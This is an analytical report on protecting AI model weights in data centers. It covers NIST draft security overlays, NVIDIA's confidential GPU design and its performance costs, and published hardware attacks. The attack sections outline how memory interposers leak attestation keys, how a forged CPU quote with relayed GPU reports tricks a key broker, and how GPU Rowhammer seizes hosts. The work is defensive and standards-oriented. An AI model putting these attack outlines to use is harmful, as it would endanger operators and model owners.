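Several parties with conflicting interests share these machines, which Guo and Tomlinson call a three-way "Trust Dilemma". Suppose a hospital sends patient records to a developer's model running in a cloud operator's data center. The hospital wants to keep the records private, and the developer wants to protect the model's weights from theft and sabotage. The operator has to protect its machines from malicious code that either might bring.

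Some of the draft's recommendations make this harder to resolve. Guo and Tomlinson advise operators to log users' queries together with the model's responses, partly to detect distillation, in which someone trains a cheaper copy of a model on its answers. Distillation is a real concern for weight protection because it works without any access to the chip. But confidential computing exists partly to stop the operator from reading those queries, a conflict Guo and Tomlinson don't address. The monitoring software could run inside the TEE and release only alerts, but the hospital would then want to attest that software too.

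The accelerator's maker is a fourth party to the dilemma, because none of the other three can repair a flaw in the chip's root of trust.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* addresses the same gap in standards more narrowly. It considers only data centers with one owner and one tenant that train frontier models, because including inference and other ownership arrangements multiplies the problems. This scope is sensible for making progress on training, but it leaves out the conflicts that arise when a developer serves its model from someone else's machines.

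### The remedies for hardware

Guo and Tomlinson devote two paragraphs to hardware protection, one recommending a hardware root of trust and the other confidential computing. They do not mention attestation, key release or how these protections would extend from the CPU to an accelerator.

The draft's definitions also add to the confusion over terms. The draft describes a root of trust as immutable, whereas Bartock and colleagues allowed for one in firmware that the maker can update. It also says that confidential computing ensures data "remains encrypted and isolated". If that applies to data in HBM, the definition would again exclude the H100.

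An assessor could not test a data center against these paragraphs. "Use a hardware root of trust" does not specify which chips need one or what it must check. A testable version might require every accelerator to refuse firmware without a valid signature from the accelerator's maker, which the assessor could check by trying to load an altered copy. A threat analysis can reasonably omit this detail, and Guo and Tomlinson call their recommendations basic. They expect guidelines to follow, which NIST usually writes as overlays.

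### How an overlay works

An overlay starts from a baseline, a ready-made set of controls from SP 800-53. A companion document, SP 800-53B, defines low, moderate and high baselines according to how much harm a breach would do.

The draft of SP 800-234, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), starts from the moderate baseline of 287 controls and adds one, on simultaneous user sessions. It tailors 60 of the resulting 288 with guidance or discussion, either for the whole system or for particular zones, and leaves the other 228 unchanged. The final version, published in May 2026 (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026), also tailors 60 controls.

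Several choices in the 2025 draft make sense for a research supercomputer but would leave model weights exposed:

| Subject | Approach in the 2025 HPC draft | Problem for model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Internal traffic | Encryption may be impractical; a private network can substitute | Anyone who reaches the links between accelerators can read the traffic |
| Logging | The computing zone has the lowest priority | The decrypted weights are in that zone |
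| Repeated authentication | Operators often set the interval to infinity so as not to interrupt long jobs | A machine attested once could run for weeks after its state changes |
| Vulnerability scans | Scanning one of several identical nodes may be enough | An attacker may have tampered with only one of them |

Guo, Licata and colleagues wrote for performance-conscious laboratories and did not claim to cover every case. They note that a system shared by several tenants may need its own overlay. Most commercial AI data centers are shared in this way. The moderate baseline may also be too low to protect the weights of frontier models. A separate overlay for SL5, the highest security level on RAND's scale, addresses far more capable attackers.

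### A worked example: clearing an accelerator

The HPC draft tailors one control, SC-4, specifically to accelerators. In SP 800-53, SC-4 requires organizations to prevent unauthorized and unintended transfers of information through shared resources. For the computing zone, Guo and colleagues add only that systems with accelerators should clear each accelerator of a user's data before assigning it to the next user.

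Suppose a developer has been serving the 400 GB model from a node with five accelerators, and the operator now wants to give the node to another company. The sentence leaves it unclear to an assessor whether the developer's weights count as "user data". It also doesn't specify whether memory is "cleared" when the driver marks it as free, which leaves the contents in place. If "user" is taken literally, the rule could require the developer to wipe and reload the chips for each of the thousands of people who may use the model in an hour.

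An adapted control for an accelerator node could have five parts:

1. **Data.** The control covers weights, keys, cached conversations and intermediate results, in HBM, in the chip's smaller memories and in any buffers on the host.
2. **Occasions.** The operator clears all of these before assigning the node to another tenant, before enabling debugging or switching off confidential computing, and before removing a chip for repair. After a crash, clearing comes before any other work. Between users of the same model, the service clears only the departing user's data.
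3. **Result.** The next tenant cannot recover any of the earlier data. The chip may achieve this by overwriting the memory or, if it encrypts its memory, by destroying the key.
4. **Evidence.** Each accelerator signs a record with its identity, its firmware version and the outcome. The operator's scheduling software keeps a chip out of service until it has a valid record.
5. **Test.** An assessor fills the memory with a known pattern, has the operator reassign the node, and searches for the pattern as the new tenant. The assessor then repeats the test after forcing a crash midway through a job.

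The third part specifies a result rather than a method because the chips differ so much. Overwriting memory would be pointless on a chip that can destroy an encryption key, but some chips don't encrypt their memory and so have no key to destroy.

The added time is a weak objection to this control. If an accelerator can write 2 TB per second, it can overwrite 80 GB in 80 / 2,000 = 0.04 seconds, and the five chips can do so at the same time. Resetting the chips and loading the next model would take much longer.

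However, the test cannot check memory that the firmware reserves for itself, because a tenant cannot read it. The assessor would need documents from the chip's maker, or special access, to check those areas. The control also covers only leftover data, so it does not stop an operator from reading HBM while the model is running. The overlay would need further controls on isolation and attestation to address that risk.

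### Comments and next steps

The comment period closed on September 25, 2026. By early October, NIST did not appear to have published any of the comments or a revised draft.

*A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley published on Mondaq, was an early outside reaction to the draft. Wiley observes that Guo and Tomlinson present security as a responsibility shared by operators, users and model owners, but that most of the measures fall on operators. It urges companies to ask NIST for flexibility, since a voluntary guideline may later become part of procurement rules. Wiley is right about the operators, but it is strange to ask for flexibility when the draft has no firm requirements yet. Chip makers have even less to do under the draft than users and model owners, although only chip makers can add most of the missing protections.

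NIST held a virtual workshop on July 22 and 23 as part of its effort on standards for AI data centers, according to its *Securing AI Data Center*. NIST is also preparing SP 800-53 overlays for AI systems, but Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025) describes these as organized around five categories of use, such as generative AI applications, rather than around hardware.

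In autumn 2026, NIST was planning incident-response guidance for AI models and their supporting infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. It may also expand its advice on logs and forensic evidence. CAISI, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is also involved in this work. Accelerator logs, such as a record of each failed attestation or firmware change, would fit in the advice on logs.

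An overlay for AI data centers could take years. NIST published its final analysis of supercomputers in February 2024 and the final overlay 27 months later, in May 2026. If it finished SP 800-239 in January 2027 and kept the same pace, the overlay for AI data centers would arrive in April 2029. NIST could move faster this time because it can adapt the existing overlay, but it would have to write the controls for accelerators almost from scratch.

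## NVIDIA's confidential GPUs: how they protect weights and what the protection costs

NVIDIA's confidential GPUs already do much of what NIST's two drafts leave out. They can prove their identity, encrypt their traffic with the CPU, and keep the host's software out of the memory that holds the weights. NVIDIA has built these features into three generations of chips: Hopper (including the H100), Blackwell (including the B200 and B300), and Rubin.

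NVIDIA describes the design in outline but keeps most of the firmware closed. Much of what outsiders know about the details comes from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study from IBM Research and Ohio State University first circulated as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*. The study used an H100, so the steps below describe that chip unless another is named.

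### From power-on to inference

A confidential GPU needs a CPU that supports Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV, so that the CPU can run a confidential virtual machine, a whole virtual machine inside a TEE. For AMD CPUs, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) recommends the extension SEV-SNP, which also protects memory against tampering. The GPU's driver runs inside the virtual machine and holds the keys for the GPU's traffic, so an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine also gets past the GPU's protection.

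The GPU's identity depends on a private key that NVIDIA fuses into the chip during manufacturing. In a 2026 blog post, NVIDIA says the chip never exposes this key to software, firmware or the host.

At power-on, three small processors inside the GPU start one after another: the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the chip, and a security processor called SEC2. Each runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The GSP's firmware comes with the driver, which places it in memory that the host can read and change. The FSP copies the first part of this firmware before verifying its signature, so the host presumably gains nothing by swapping the original afterwards. Nertney and Mandakolathur add that the hardware blocks changes to loaded firmware until the next reset.

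Normally, an administrator on the host can read and write the GPU's memory over PCIe, along with its registers, the small storage cells that configure the chip. Confidential mode turns on a firewall that blocks nearly all of this access. Most of the HBM becomes a "compute protected region" that the host cannot reach.

The driver and the GSP then set up an encrypted session using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard that lets components of a computer authenticate each other and agree on keys. They derive 44 keys from a shared master secret. Six protect traffic with the GSP, six protect traffic with SEC2, and 32 protect the eight copy engines, which move data in and out of the chip. Each copy engine has four keys because applications and the driver use separate keys, and each needs one for incoming data and one for outgoing data. Every message also uses a counter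 that advances each time, so the GPU rejects an old message that the host records and replays.

NVIDIA (2025) warned in its release notes that transfers fail when these counters run out on an H100, and advised customers to replace the keys often. But at that time, customers could not replace keys on a running Blackwell GPU or in Hopper's eight-GPU mode. In the eight-GPU mode, they had to restart the virtual machine to get new keys. Barker and Barker's draft suggests replacing keys that protect heavy traffic after about a day or a week, but a model may stay loaded for weeks.

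Next, a verifier program asks the GPU for evidence. In the version Gu and colleagues traced, the verifier runs inside the virtual machine and works as follows:

1. It collects five certificates, which link the GPU's attestation key to its fused identity key and then to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, so that a compromised driver cannot supply a false one. It also asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
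2. It requests the attestation report, which has 64 measurements. The GPU signs the report with the attestation key, which it derives from the fused secret and the firmware measurements.
3. It downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for that driver and firmware version and compares them with the report. If any measurement differs from the allowed values, the GPU fails.

The driver sends no work to the GPU until the GPU is marked as ready. The attestation software can do this after a successful check, but users can also do it manually, according to NVIDIA's release notes. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a stricter design, in which the GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds. But Gu and colleagues' trace of the H100 shows that, on that chip, the driver and GPU agree on their keys before the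 verifier starts. The owner of the weights should therefore rely on the key broker, not the GPU, to block an unverified machine.

NVIDIA offers an online verifier that checks the GPU's report together with the CPU's measurements. If both pass, the model's key can go to the virtual machine. This check was missing from NIST's prototype, where the broker could not determine whether the GPUs had confidential mode on. However, NVIDIA's post does not explain how the service confirms that the CPU and GPU are in the same server. NVIDIA also calls attestation "typically a one-time startup event" in the post, but recommends in the release notes that users attest regularly.

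The virtual machine now decrypts the weights in its own protected memory. The GPU cannot read that memory, so the software in the virtual machine encrypts the weights again with AES-GCM, a form of AES that also detects tampering. It puts the result in a bounce buffer, a stretch of ordinary memory that the GPU and the host can both reach. A copy engine fetches the data, checks it and decrypts it into the protected region. The GPU then computes on unencrypted weights. Prompts and answers also pass through the bounce buffer. Newer protocols for direct access could make the buffer unnecessary.

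### What outside tests established

Gu and colleagues modified NVIDIA's open-source drivers to record the drivers' traffic with the GPU, and loaded altered libraries to observe the closed-source software indirectly. They also inspected the shared memory from the host, as a malicious administrator might. They passed only one GPU at a time to a virtual machine, so they did not test the links between GPUs.

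Researchers tested the firewall by reading all 4.2 million positions in the H100's register space, once in ordinary mode and once in confidential mode. The share that returned a non-zero value fell from 7.94% to 0.02%. This drop is strong evidence that the firewall works, but 1,042 positions remained readable, and NVIDIA has not documented their purpose. The scan also cannot show whether a zero comes from a blocked register or an empty one.

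They then examined six routes for data between the virtual machine and the GPU:

| Route | What they found | Possible use to an attacker on the host |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Encrypted contents, readable queue headers | Track activity, and perhaps reorder, repeat or drop commands |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Encrypted contents, but large transfers take longer | Estimate the size of a transfer |
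| Reports of memory faults | Encrypted contents, readable position marker | Very little |
| Memory shared between CPU and GPU programs | Some SEC2 command queues unprotected | Perhaps redirect the GPU to other commands, unless signature checks stop it |
| Memory clearing | Signed but readable commands, unprotected completion signal | See when clearing happens, or falsify the signal |
| Application data, including model weights | Closed software, so no direct observation | Unknown |

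The last route matters most for weight protection. Gu and colleagues saw NVIDIA's software fetch the keys for this route and inferred that the software must encrypt weights and prompts, because the design would make no sense otherwise. The inference is plausible, but they did not test it. They did not report recovering weights or prompts by any of the six routes.

The memory-clearing result affects the control on leftover data sketched earlier for an accelerator node. An attacker who falsified the completion signal might cause the driver to treat the GPU's memory as cleared when it was not. Gu and colleagues did not demonstrate this attack, but the possibility is a reason to require a record signed by the GPU itself.

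Gu and colleagues had to infer some of the chip's internal organization. NVIDIA said in a talk that the FSP handles attestation and sets up confidential mode, but its patents describe SEC2 doing both. The researchers also could not see how the GSP starts SEC2. They argue that it makes no difference to security whether the FSP or SEC2 does this work, because both are inside the trusted boundary. That may be enough for a customer, but an assessor has to know which component to examine.

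### Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

The three generations differ most in how many GPUs they can protect together:

| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of HBM | Access control without encryption | Access control; sources disagree on encryption | NVIDIA claims protection of memory |
| Links between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted in the multi-GPU mode | Inside the protected group |
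| Largest protected group | 8 GPUs and 4 switches | 8 GPUs | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs |
| Training | Up to 8 GPUs, over unencrypted links | Tested on 8 GPUs | NVIDIA claims protection of training data |

Hopper has two modes. In the first, each virtual machine gets one GPU, whose memory is far too small for the 400 GB model from the earlier example. The second, called Protected PCIe, gives a single virtual machine eight GPUs and the four NVSwitches that connect them. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory in total, so the model fits. NVIDIA extended attestation to the switches for this mode, but traffic over NVLink remains unencrypted, so an attacker who taps a link could still read it.

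Blackwell adds encryption for NVLink. In August 2025 NVIDIA supported only one B200 per virtual machine, a limit it called temporary. By the time of its 2026 blog post, it supported up to eight, with encrypted links.

Rubin extends the protected group to a whole rack, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*. This would let much larger models run without leaving the group. Rubin also makes encryption harder because its links are faster. VentureBeat lists NVLink at 3.6 TB per second for each Rubin GPU, twice the Blackwell figure. NVIDIA claims that performance stays close to that of an unencrypted rack. The measurements below are all from Hopper and Blackwell.

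Sources disagree on whether Blackwell encrypts its HBM. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) write in *Confidential LLM Inference* that the B100 introduces HBM encryption, but they could not test it because no cloud offered them a B100 in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid write that data stays encrypted in GPU memory, but their list of what the system encrypts includes only PCIe transfers, the command channel and NVLink.

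The B200 and B300 probably restrict access to HBM without encrypting it, as the H100 does. NVIDIA's release notes specify encryption between the GPU and its memory for one Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000, which has its memory outside the GPU's package. Neither the entry for the B200 nor the 2026 blog post on Blackwell includes such a statement. NVIDIA does not say outright in either document that the HBM is unencrypted, so a buyer should ask for a written answer.

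Encrypting the GPU's memory would help against someone who reads the memory chips directly. Gu and colleagues leave this attack out of their threat model because it involves opening the package and could easily destroy the chip. Encryption would do little against an attacker who controls the GPU's own firmware, since the chip has to decrypt the weights to use them. NVIDIA may not encrypt the memory partly because encryption would have to keep up with the HBM bandwidth, which VentureBeat puts at about 8 TB per second for a Blackwell GPU and 22 TB per second for a Rubin GPU.

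### Why small pieces of work cost most

Published figures for the performance loss from confidential mode vary widely. Asad and Grunseid measured throughput losses from almost nothing to about 48%, and they cite reports of penalties of 40% to 87% on other models with unmodified software. They explain most of this variation by measuring individual operations on a server with eight B200s.

A GPU runs a model as a long series of kernels, small programs that each perform an operation such as a matrix multiplication. Submitting one kernel took 3.45 microseconds (µs) in ordinary mode and 15.7 µs in confidential mode, because the command has to cross an encrypted channel. The extra 12 µs or so is the same for a tiny kernel as for a huge one. If generating the next token normally takes time *T* and needs *n* submissions, each with an extra cost *c*, then

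slowdown = *nc* / *T*

For a model with 9 billion parameters running in vLLM, a common program for serving models, *n* was about 185 and *T* was 4.51 milliseconds (ms). The formula gives an increase in time per step of 185 × 0.012 / 4.51 = 49%, and the measured increase was about 50%. Serving more users at once makes each step longer without adding submissions, so if *T* grew to 15 ms, the same delay would add only 15%.

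Software can avoid most of this delay by recording the whole series of kernels and submitting it as one unit, which NVIDIA calls a CUDA graph. In a synthetic test with 181 submissions per step, confidential mode made the step 2.41 times as long without a graph and 1.04 times as long with one. The formula is only approximate, since it accounts for 2.2 of the 3.7 ms that confidential mode added in the test without a graph. Asad and Grunseid call 12 µs of extra time per submission a minimum, and the extra time rose to about 31 µs with eight GPUs.

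Traffic between the CPU and GPU is slow for a different reason. The CPU encrypts everything that goes into the bounce buffer, and the current software uses only about one CPU core per GPU for this. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second in one test. Elsewhere in the paper they report 3.5 GB per second, compared with 51.6 GB per second in ordinary mode, and they don't explain why this result is lower than the 10 GB per second in the first test.

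Loading the 400 GB model onto eight GPUs means sending 50 GB to each. If all eight load in parallel, this takes about 1 second at the ordinary speed, 5 seconds at 10 GB per second and 14 seconds at 3.5 GB per second. The delay matters little at startup, but a service that keeps some of the weights or users' cached conversations in the CPU's memory has to fetch them repeatedly, and each fetch is slower.

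Even very small transfers can slow serving if the GPU has to wait for them. Serving software normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode, the program must wait for the copy to finish. With unmodified SGLang, another serving program, this reduced a small model's throughput on one GPU by 34% to 39%. At the highest load, the GPU was busy 57% of the time, down from 74%.

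Moving the copy to a separate worker removes most of the loss. Asad and Grunseid report a penalty of under 1% with this and related changes, but they measured it on a model with 72 billion parameters, while the unmodified test used one with 8 billion. Each step takes longer on a larger model, so fixed delays would slow it proportionally less even without the changes. A single-GPU test is better evidence for the fix, which cut the time per token in confidential mode from 8.68 to 5.63 ms, matching ordinary mode.

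### The cost of encrypted links

Encrypting NVLink also slows models that run on several GPUs. Asad and Grunseid found that it slowed direct transfers between GPUs by 11% to 18% and raised the delay for a small message from 3.7 to 14.5 µs. They report a slowdown of about 10% for operations that combine data from all GPUs, but their figures for one such operation show a drop from 185 to 156 GB per second, which is 16%.

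How much this protection slows a service depends on how often the GPUs have to wait for each other. With tensor parallelism, which splits each layer of the model across GPUs, they must combine their results at every layer. They exchange a lot of data while the model processes a prompt, but little for each token it generates. For a 229-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, the loss fell from 14.4% with 256-token answers to 1.1% with 2,048-token answers. The 1.1% figure came from a single run. Two sessions of five runs each at the longer length gave more reliable figures of 2.8% and 3.6%. Using four GPUs halved the loss to 1.5% and kept 94% of the eight-GPU throughput.

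Training exchanges a lot of data throughout, so it is harder to protect without slowing it down. On eight GPUs, protection made a training step 13% longer for an ordinary dense model and 11% longer for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. In FP8, it made the dense model's step 24% longer.

Confidential mode also blocks GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory directly, so data sent between servers during training has to pass through both servers' CPUs. Asad and Grunseid did not measure this, but it affects large training runs because they use many servers.

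### How the measurements compare

| Test | Setup | Loss in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100, 7 billion parameters | 4–8% of throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, 8 billion parameters, unmodified software | 34–39% of throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s, 229 billion parameters, tuned software, long answers | 1.5% or about 3% of throughput |
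| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | Steps 11–24% longer |
| NVIDIA | B300s, 397 billion parameters | 1.0–7.5% of throughput |

Asad and Grunseid's study has the most informative design. They used the same server, disks and GPUs for each pair of runs, and changed only whether confidential mode was on for the GPU and the virtual machine. Single runs still varied by about two percentage points. Both work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if customers think confidential computing adds little overhead, although they also publish the unfavorable results. They did not measure attestation or startup time, or test whether the protection works.

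Chrapek and colleagues compared confidential and non-confidential virtual machines rented from Azure, so other differences between the machines could have affected their results. The performance loss fell from 7.5% to 4.4% as they gave the GPU more work at once, which is consistent with fixed delays causing the loss. The model fit on one GPU, so the test did not involve NVLink.

The researchers also ran models entirely on Intel CPUs, where protection reduced throughput by less than 10% on a single processor. For small workloads, the confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token as the protected CPU, but the CPU's cost advantage disappeared at a batch of 128 requests. The researchers consider the CPUs more secure than the H100 because CPUs encrypt both their memory and the links between processors. Intel supported the study, but the results also show that CPUs are not an alternative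 for the largest models. A model with 70 billion parameters missed the target of 200 ms per token when protected on two processors.

The results for vLLM are hard to reconcile. Chrapek and colleagues measured a loss of 4% to 8% on an H100, while Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about a third on a B200 with a model of similar size. A faster GPU finishes each step sooner, so the same delay takes up a larger share of the total time. The batch sizes, CPUs and software versions also differed, and neither study isolates the cause.

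NVIDIA claims that confidential inference reaches "up to 98%" of ordinary performance. It tested a model with 397 billion parameters in FP8, almost exactly the size of the 400 GB example. Only two of the 14 throughput results reached 98%, and the average was about 96%. The penalty is still small, but a buyer should plan for the average or the worst case. NVIDIA says it measured the time to the first token, the delay users notice most, but does not report it.

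### What a standard should require vendors to disclose

These tests show which facts a buyer cannot easily get from the attestation report or a single performance figure. A standard should require accelerator vendors to publish the following for each product:

1. **Memory.** Whether the chip encrypts each kind of memory, detects tampering with it or only restricts access. If it encrypts, the vendor should also say who creates the key and when the chip destroys it.
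2. **Groups of chips.** How many accelerators each mode can protect together, which links it encrypts and how attestation identifies the mode.
3. **Access from the host.** Which registers, command headers and signals the host can still read or change in confidential mode, and why.
4. **Evidence.** What each measurement in the attestation report covers, and which firmware no measurement covers.
5. **Enforcement.** Which component refuses work before attestation succeeds, and how a verifier can tell that the CPU and accelerators belong to the same machine.
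6. **Session keys.** How long a key can safely stay in use, and whether the operator can replace it without stopping the service.
7. **Performance.** Paired results with confidential mode on and off, for both unmodified and tuned software. They should include short answers, time to first token, startup and, if the vendor supports it, training on several accelerators.

An attacker who controls an H100 server can repeat Gu and colleagues' scan, so vendors would have a weak case for withholding the third item on the grounds that it helps attackers. Secrecy mostly hurts buyers, who can see that 1,042 positions remain readable but can't tell whether they are harmless. Vendors have a better case for keeping firmware source code private, because it could reveal flaws that a scan would not. An independent laboratory could examine the code under a confidentiality agreement and publish its conclusions.

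The disclosures would also go out of date quickly. NVIDIA went from one protected B200 per virtual machine to eight within about a year. Each disclosure should therefore list the firmware and driver versions it applies to. NVIDIA already publishes signed reference values for each version and could publish the disclosures alongside them in a form that a key broker can read. A broker could then withhold keys from any version that leaves NVLink unencrypted.

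## Attacks on protected hardware and what they imply for a standard

A key broker releases a model's key based on evidence signed by a chip. In 2025 and 2026, researchers forged some of this evidence, corrupted GPU memory and took control of the servers that host GPUs. The attacks differ mainly in the access they require. Some require physically opening the server, others require only permission to run a program on its GPU, and some require observing hardware that several customers share.

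### Physical access to memory

Server CPUs that support confidential virtual machines encrypt main memory, so someone who taps a memory module sees only ciphertext. But they encrypt it deterministically. If *k* is the key, *a* the memory address and *m* the data, the ciphertext is

*c* = E(*k*, *a*, *m*)

The same data at the same address therefore always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can't decrypt *c*, but can see when a value recurs and compare it with values recorded earlier. *TEE Anchor* (2026) names this as a major cause of two attacks from 2025, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. In both, the attacker fits an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its slot.

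Battering RAM, developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, works on servers with the older DDR4 memory. It uses a device that KU Leuven says costs less than 50 euros. The device behaves normally while the server checks its memory at startup, and later redirects some addresses so that the attacker can replay or swap ciphertext. The researchers could read and change protected memory at will on Intel's SGX and, as the test-equipment maker Keysight (2025) explains, falsify attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP.

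*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended such attacks to current servers with DDR5 memory. The researchers built an interposer from secondhand parts for under $1,000 and tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 servers. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attacker also has to control the host's operating system, as Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. He says the attack takes three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, gives a figure of about 15. Either would fit into a repair visit, though attaching the equipment presumably takes longer.

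On the Intel machine, which was fully patched and had Intel's best status, "UpToDate", Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that certifies the CPU's attestation keys. With it, they could sign a quote containing any measurements they liked. On the AMD machine, they extracted a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD's newest protection, Ciphertext Hiding, keeps the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext but doesn't stop an attacker from reading it through a tap on the memory itself.

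The method is less suited to reading weights directly. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes it as building a dictionary of ciphertexts for "low entropy data", meaning data with few possible values. A 16-byte AES block holds 16 FP8 weights, which have far too many possible combinations for a dictionary, so an attacker would do better to target the keys.

Intel's announcement keeps physical attacks of this kind out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations, for the same reason. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that a microcode update cannot change the encryption engine. Servers already in use will therefore remain vulnerable until their owners replace them.

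Keysight blames Battering RAM and WireTap, a DDR4 predecessor of TEE.fail, on memory encryption without integrity or freshness protection. Integrity protection detects altered data, and freshness protection detects old data that someone has put back. Together they would stop Battering RAM, but detecting changes doesn't stop a device that only reads. To defeat that, the ciphertext has to change with every write, for example by including a counter *v* that goes up each time:

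*c* = E(*k*, *a*, *v*, *m*)

*t* = MAC(*k*′, *a*, *v*, *c*)

Here *t* is a tag that nobody can compute without the second key, *k*′. The counter hides repeated values, and the tag exposes altered or replayed data as long as the chip also protects the counters.

This protection takes up memory. With an 8-byte counter and an 8-byte tag for every 64 bytes, the 400 GB model from the earlier example would need another 100 GB. More efficient designs need less, but Intel dropped this protection for servers. Chuang and colleagues explain that deterministic encryption let Intel raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. *TEE Anchor* adds that Intel discontinued the older SGX, which varied its ciphertext on every write, partly because of its performance.

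### Why a broken CPU undermines a sound GPU

Chuang and colleagues got past NVIDIA's confidential computing without needing a key from an NVIDIA GPU. They presented the attestation of a GPU in another computer as their own. Two applications, one for hosting programming notebooks and one for chatting with a language model, then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE.

The trick works because software in the confidential virtual machine, on the CPU side, forwards the GPU's signed report to the verifier. The relying party's only evidence that this software is trustworthy and that the GPU is attached to the same machine is the CPU's quote.

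Suppose a cloud operator has a leaked CPU key and wants the 400 GB model. The operator sends the verifier a forged quote along with genuine reports from five confidential GPUs elsewhere. All the signatures are valid, so the broker encrypts *K* with the public key in the quote. The operator recovers *K* with the matching private key and can then decrypt the weights on any computer. A fresh random number in each request, the usual defense against replayed reports, doesn't prevent this because the operator can pass the number on to the real GPUs.

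The GPU could make this harder by signing the identity of the CPU it is attached to. A report from another server would then identify the wrong CPU. Encrypting the weights for particular GPUs, as OpenAI proposed, would also keep *K* away from the CPU. But it would protect the weights only if the GPU blocked attempts to read them back after decryption. On an H100, whoever controls the virtual machine could presumably read them back.

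CPU keys can also leak without physical access, so restricting access to the server room is not enough to protect them. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan CPUs that extracts the secret seed from which their attestation keys are derived. Judging by the title, an attacker with this seed could probably claim that a machine runs patched firmware when it doesn't.

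### Memory faults in GPUs

A Rowhammer attacker only has to run a program on the GPU. The program accesses some rows of memory so rapidly that neighboring cells lose charge and their bits flip. *GPUHammer* (2025) first demonstrated the attack on an NVIDIA GPU, the RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. The attack produced only a few flips, but according to Tom's Hardware, they reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. One flip can do this much damage because, in the 16-bit format FP16, flipping the top bit of a small weight's exponent multiplies the weight by 65,536.

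NVIDIA responded by advising customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), as TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reports. ECC stores extra bits with each block of data. On these cards, it corrects one flipped bit per block and detects two, but three flips can cause it to "correct" the data to a wrong value.

In 2026, researchers moved on from spoiling data to taking over the host. Their attacks corrupt the GPU's page tables, which determine what memory each program may use. How far the attacker gets can depend on the IOMMU, a part of the host that limits which areas of main memory a device can reach. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, notes that BIOS settings leave it off by default. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, compared their own attack with the earlier ones:

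| Attack | Flips per GB on an RTX A6000, ECC off | Most serious result | Does ECC stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined model accuracy | Yes |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the host with the IOMMU off | Yes |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the host with the IOMMU on | Yes |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Access to the host's memory with the IOMMU off | Yes |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Control of the host with the IOMMU on | No |

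GPUBreach also threatens confidentiality. Security Affairs' *GPUBreach exploit uses GPU memory bit-flips to achieve full system takeover* reports that its developers used it to leak a language model's weights. The vendors reacted mildly. According to heise online's *GPUBreach*, NVIDIA said it might update its advice, and Google paid the researchers a $600 reward.

GPUThor overturned the earlier advice. Lin and colleagues tested four workstation cards with ECC off and counted about 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per GB. These included 387 double flips, which ECC could have detected but not corrected, and two triple flips, which it would have missed. They could turn ECC on only for the A6000, because the other three cards belonged to a cloud provider that didn't offer the option. With ECC on, they caused about one uncorrectable error per hour. Each error forces a reset, and at that rate a cloud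 server would lose almost a quarter of its working time. After four days of preparation, they could also gain full control of memory in under two minutes.

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports a takeover on all four cards with ECC on, but the paper demonstrates it only on the A6000. The IOMMU also remains useful, because 26 of the 27 errors that Lin and colleagues considered exploitable on that card gave them control of the host only when the IOMMU was off.

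A driver update alone does not solve the problem. NVIDIA's August 2026 notice now recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together. OSG (2026), which supports shared research computing, summarizes the rest of the advice: monitor memory errors, review who shares each GPU, and use data center products where security matters more.

So far, these attacks have not worked on the HBM of data center accelerators. Lin and colleagues found no flips on an A30, which has HBM2, and *GPUHammer* found none on an A100. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because no attack had worked on GDDR6 either until 2025. *ColumnDisturb* (2025) reports laboratory tests in which repeated access disturbed four HBM2 chips. But those tests left the memory unrefreshed for one to four seconds, while GDDR6 refreshes every row within 32 milliseconds. They therefore don't show that a program could disturb HBM2 on a working accelerator.

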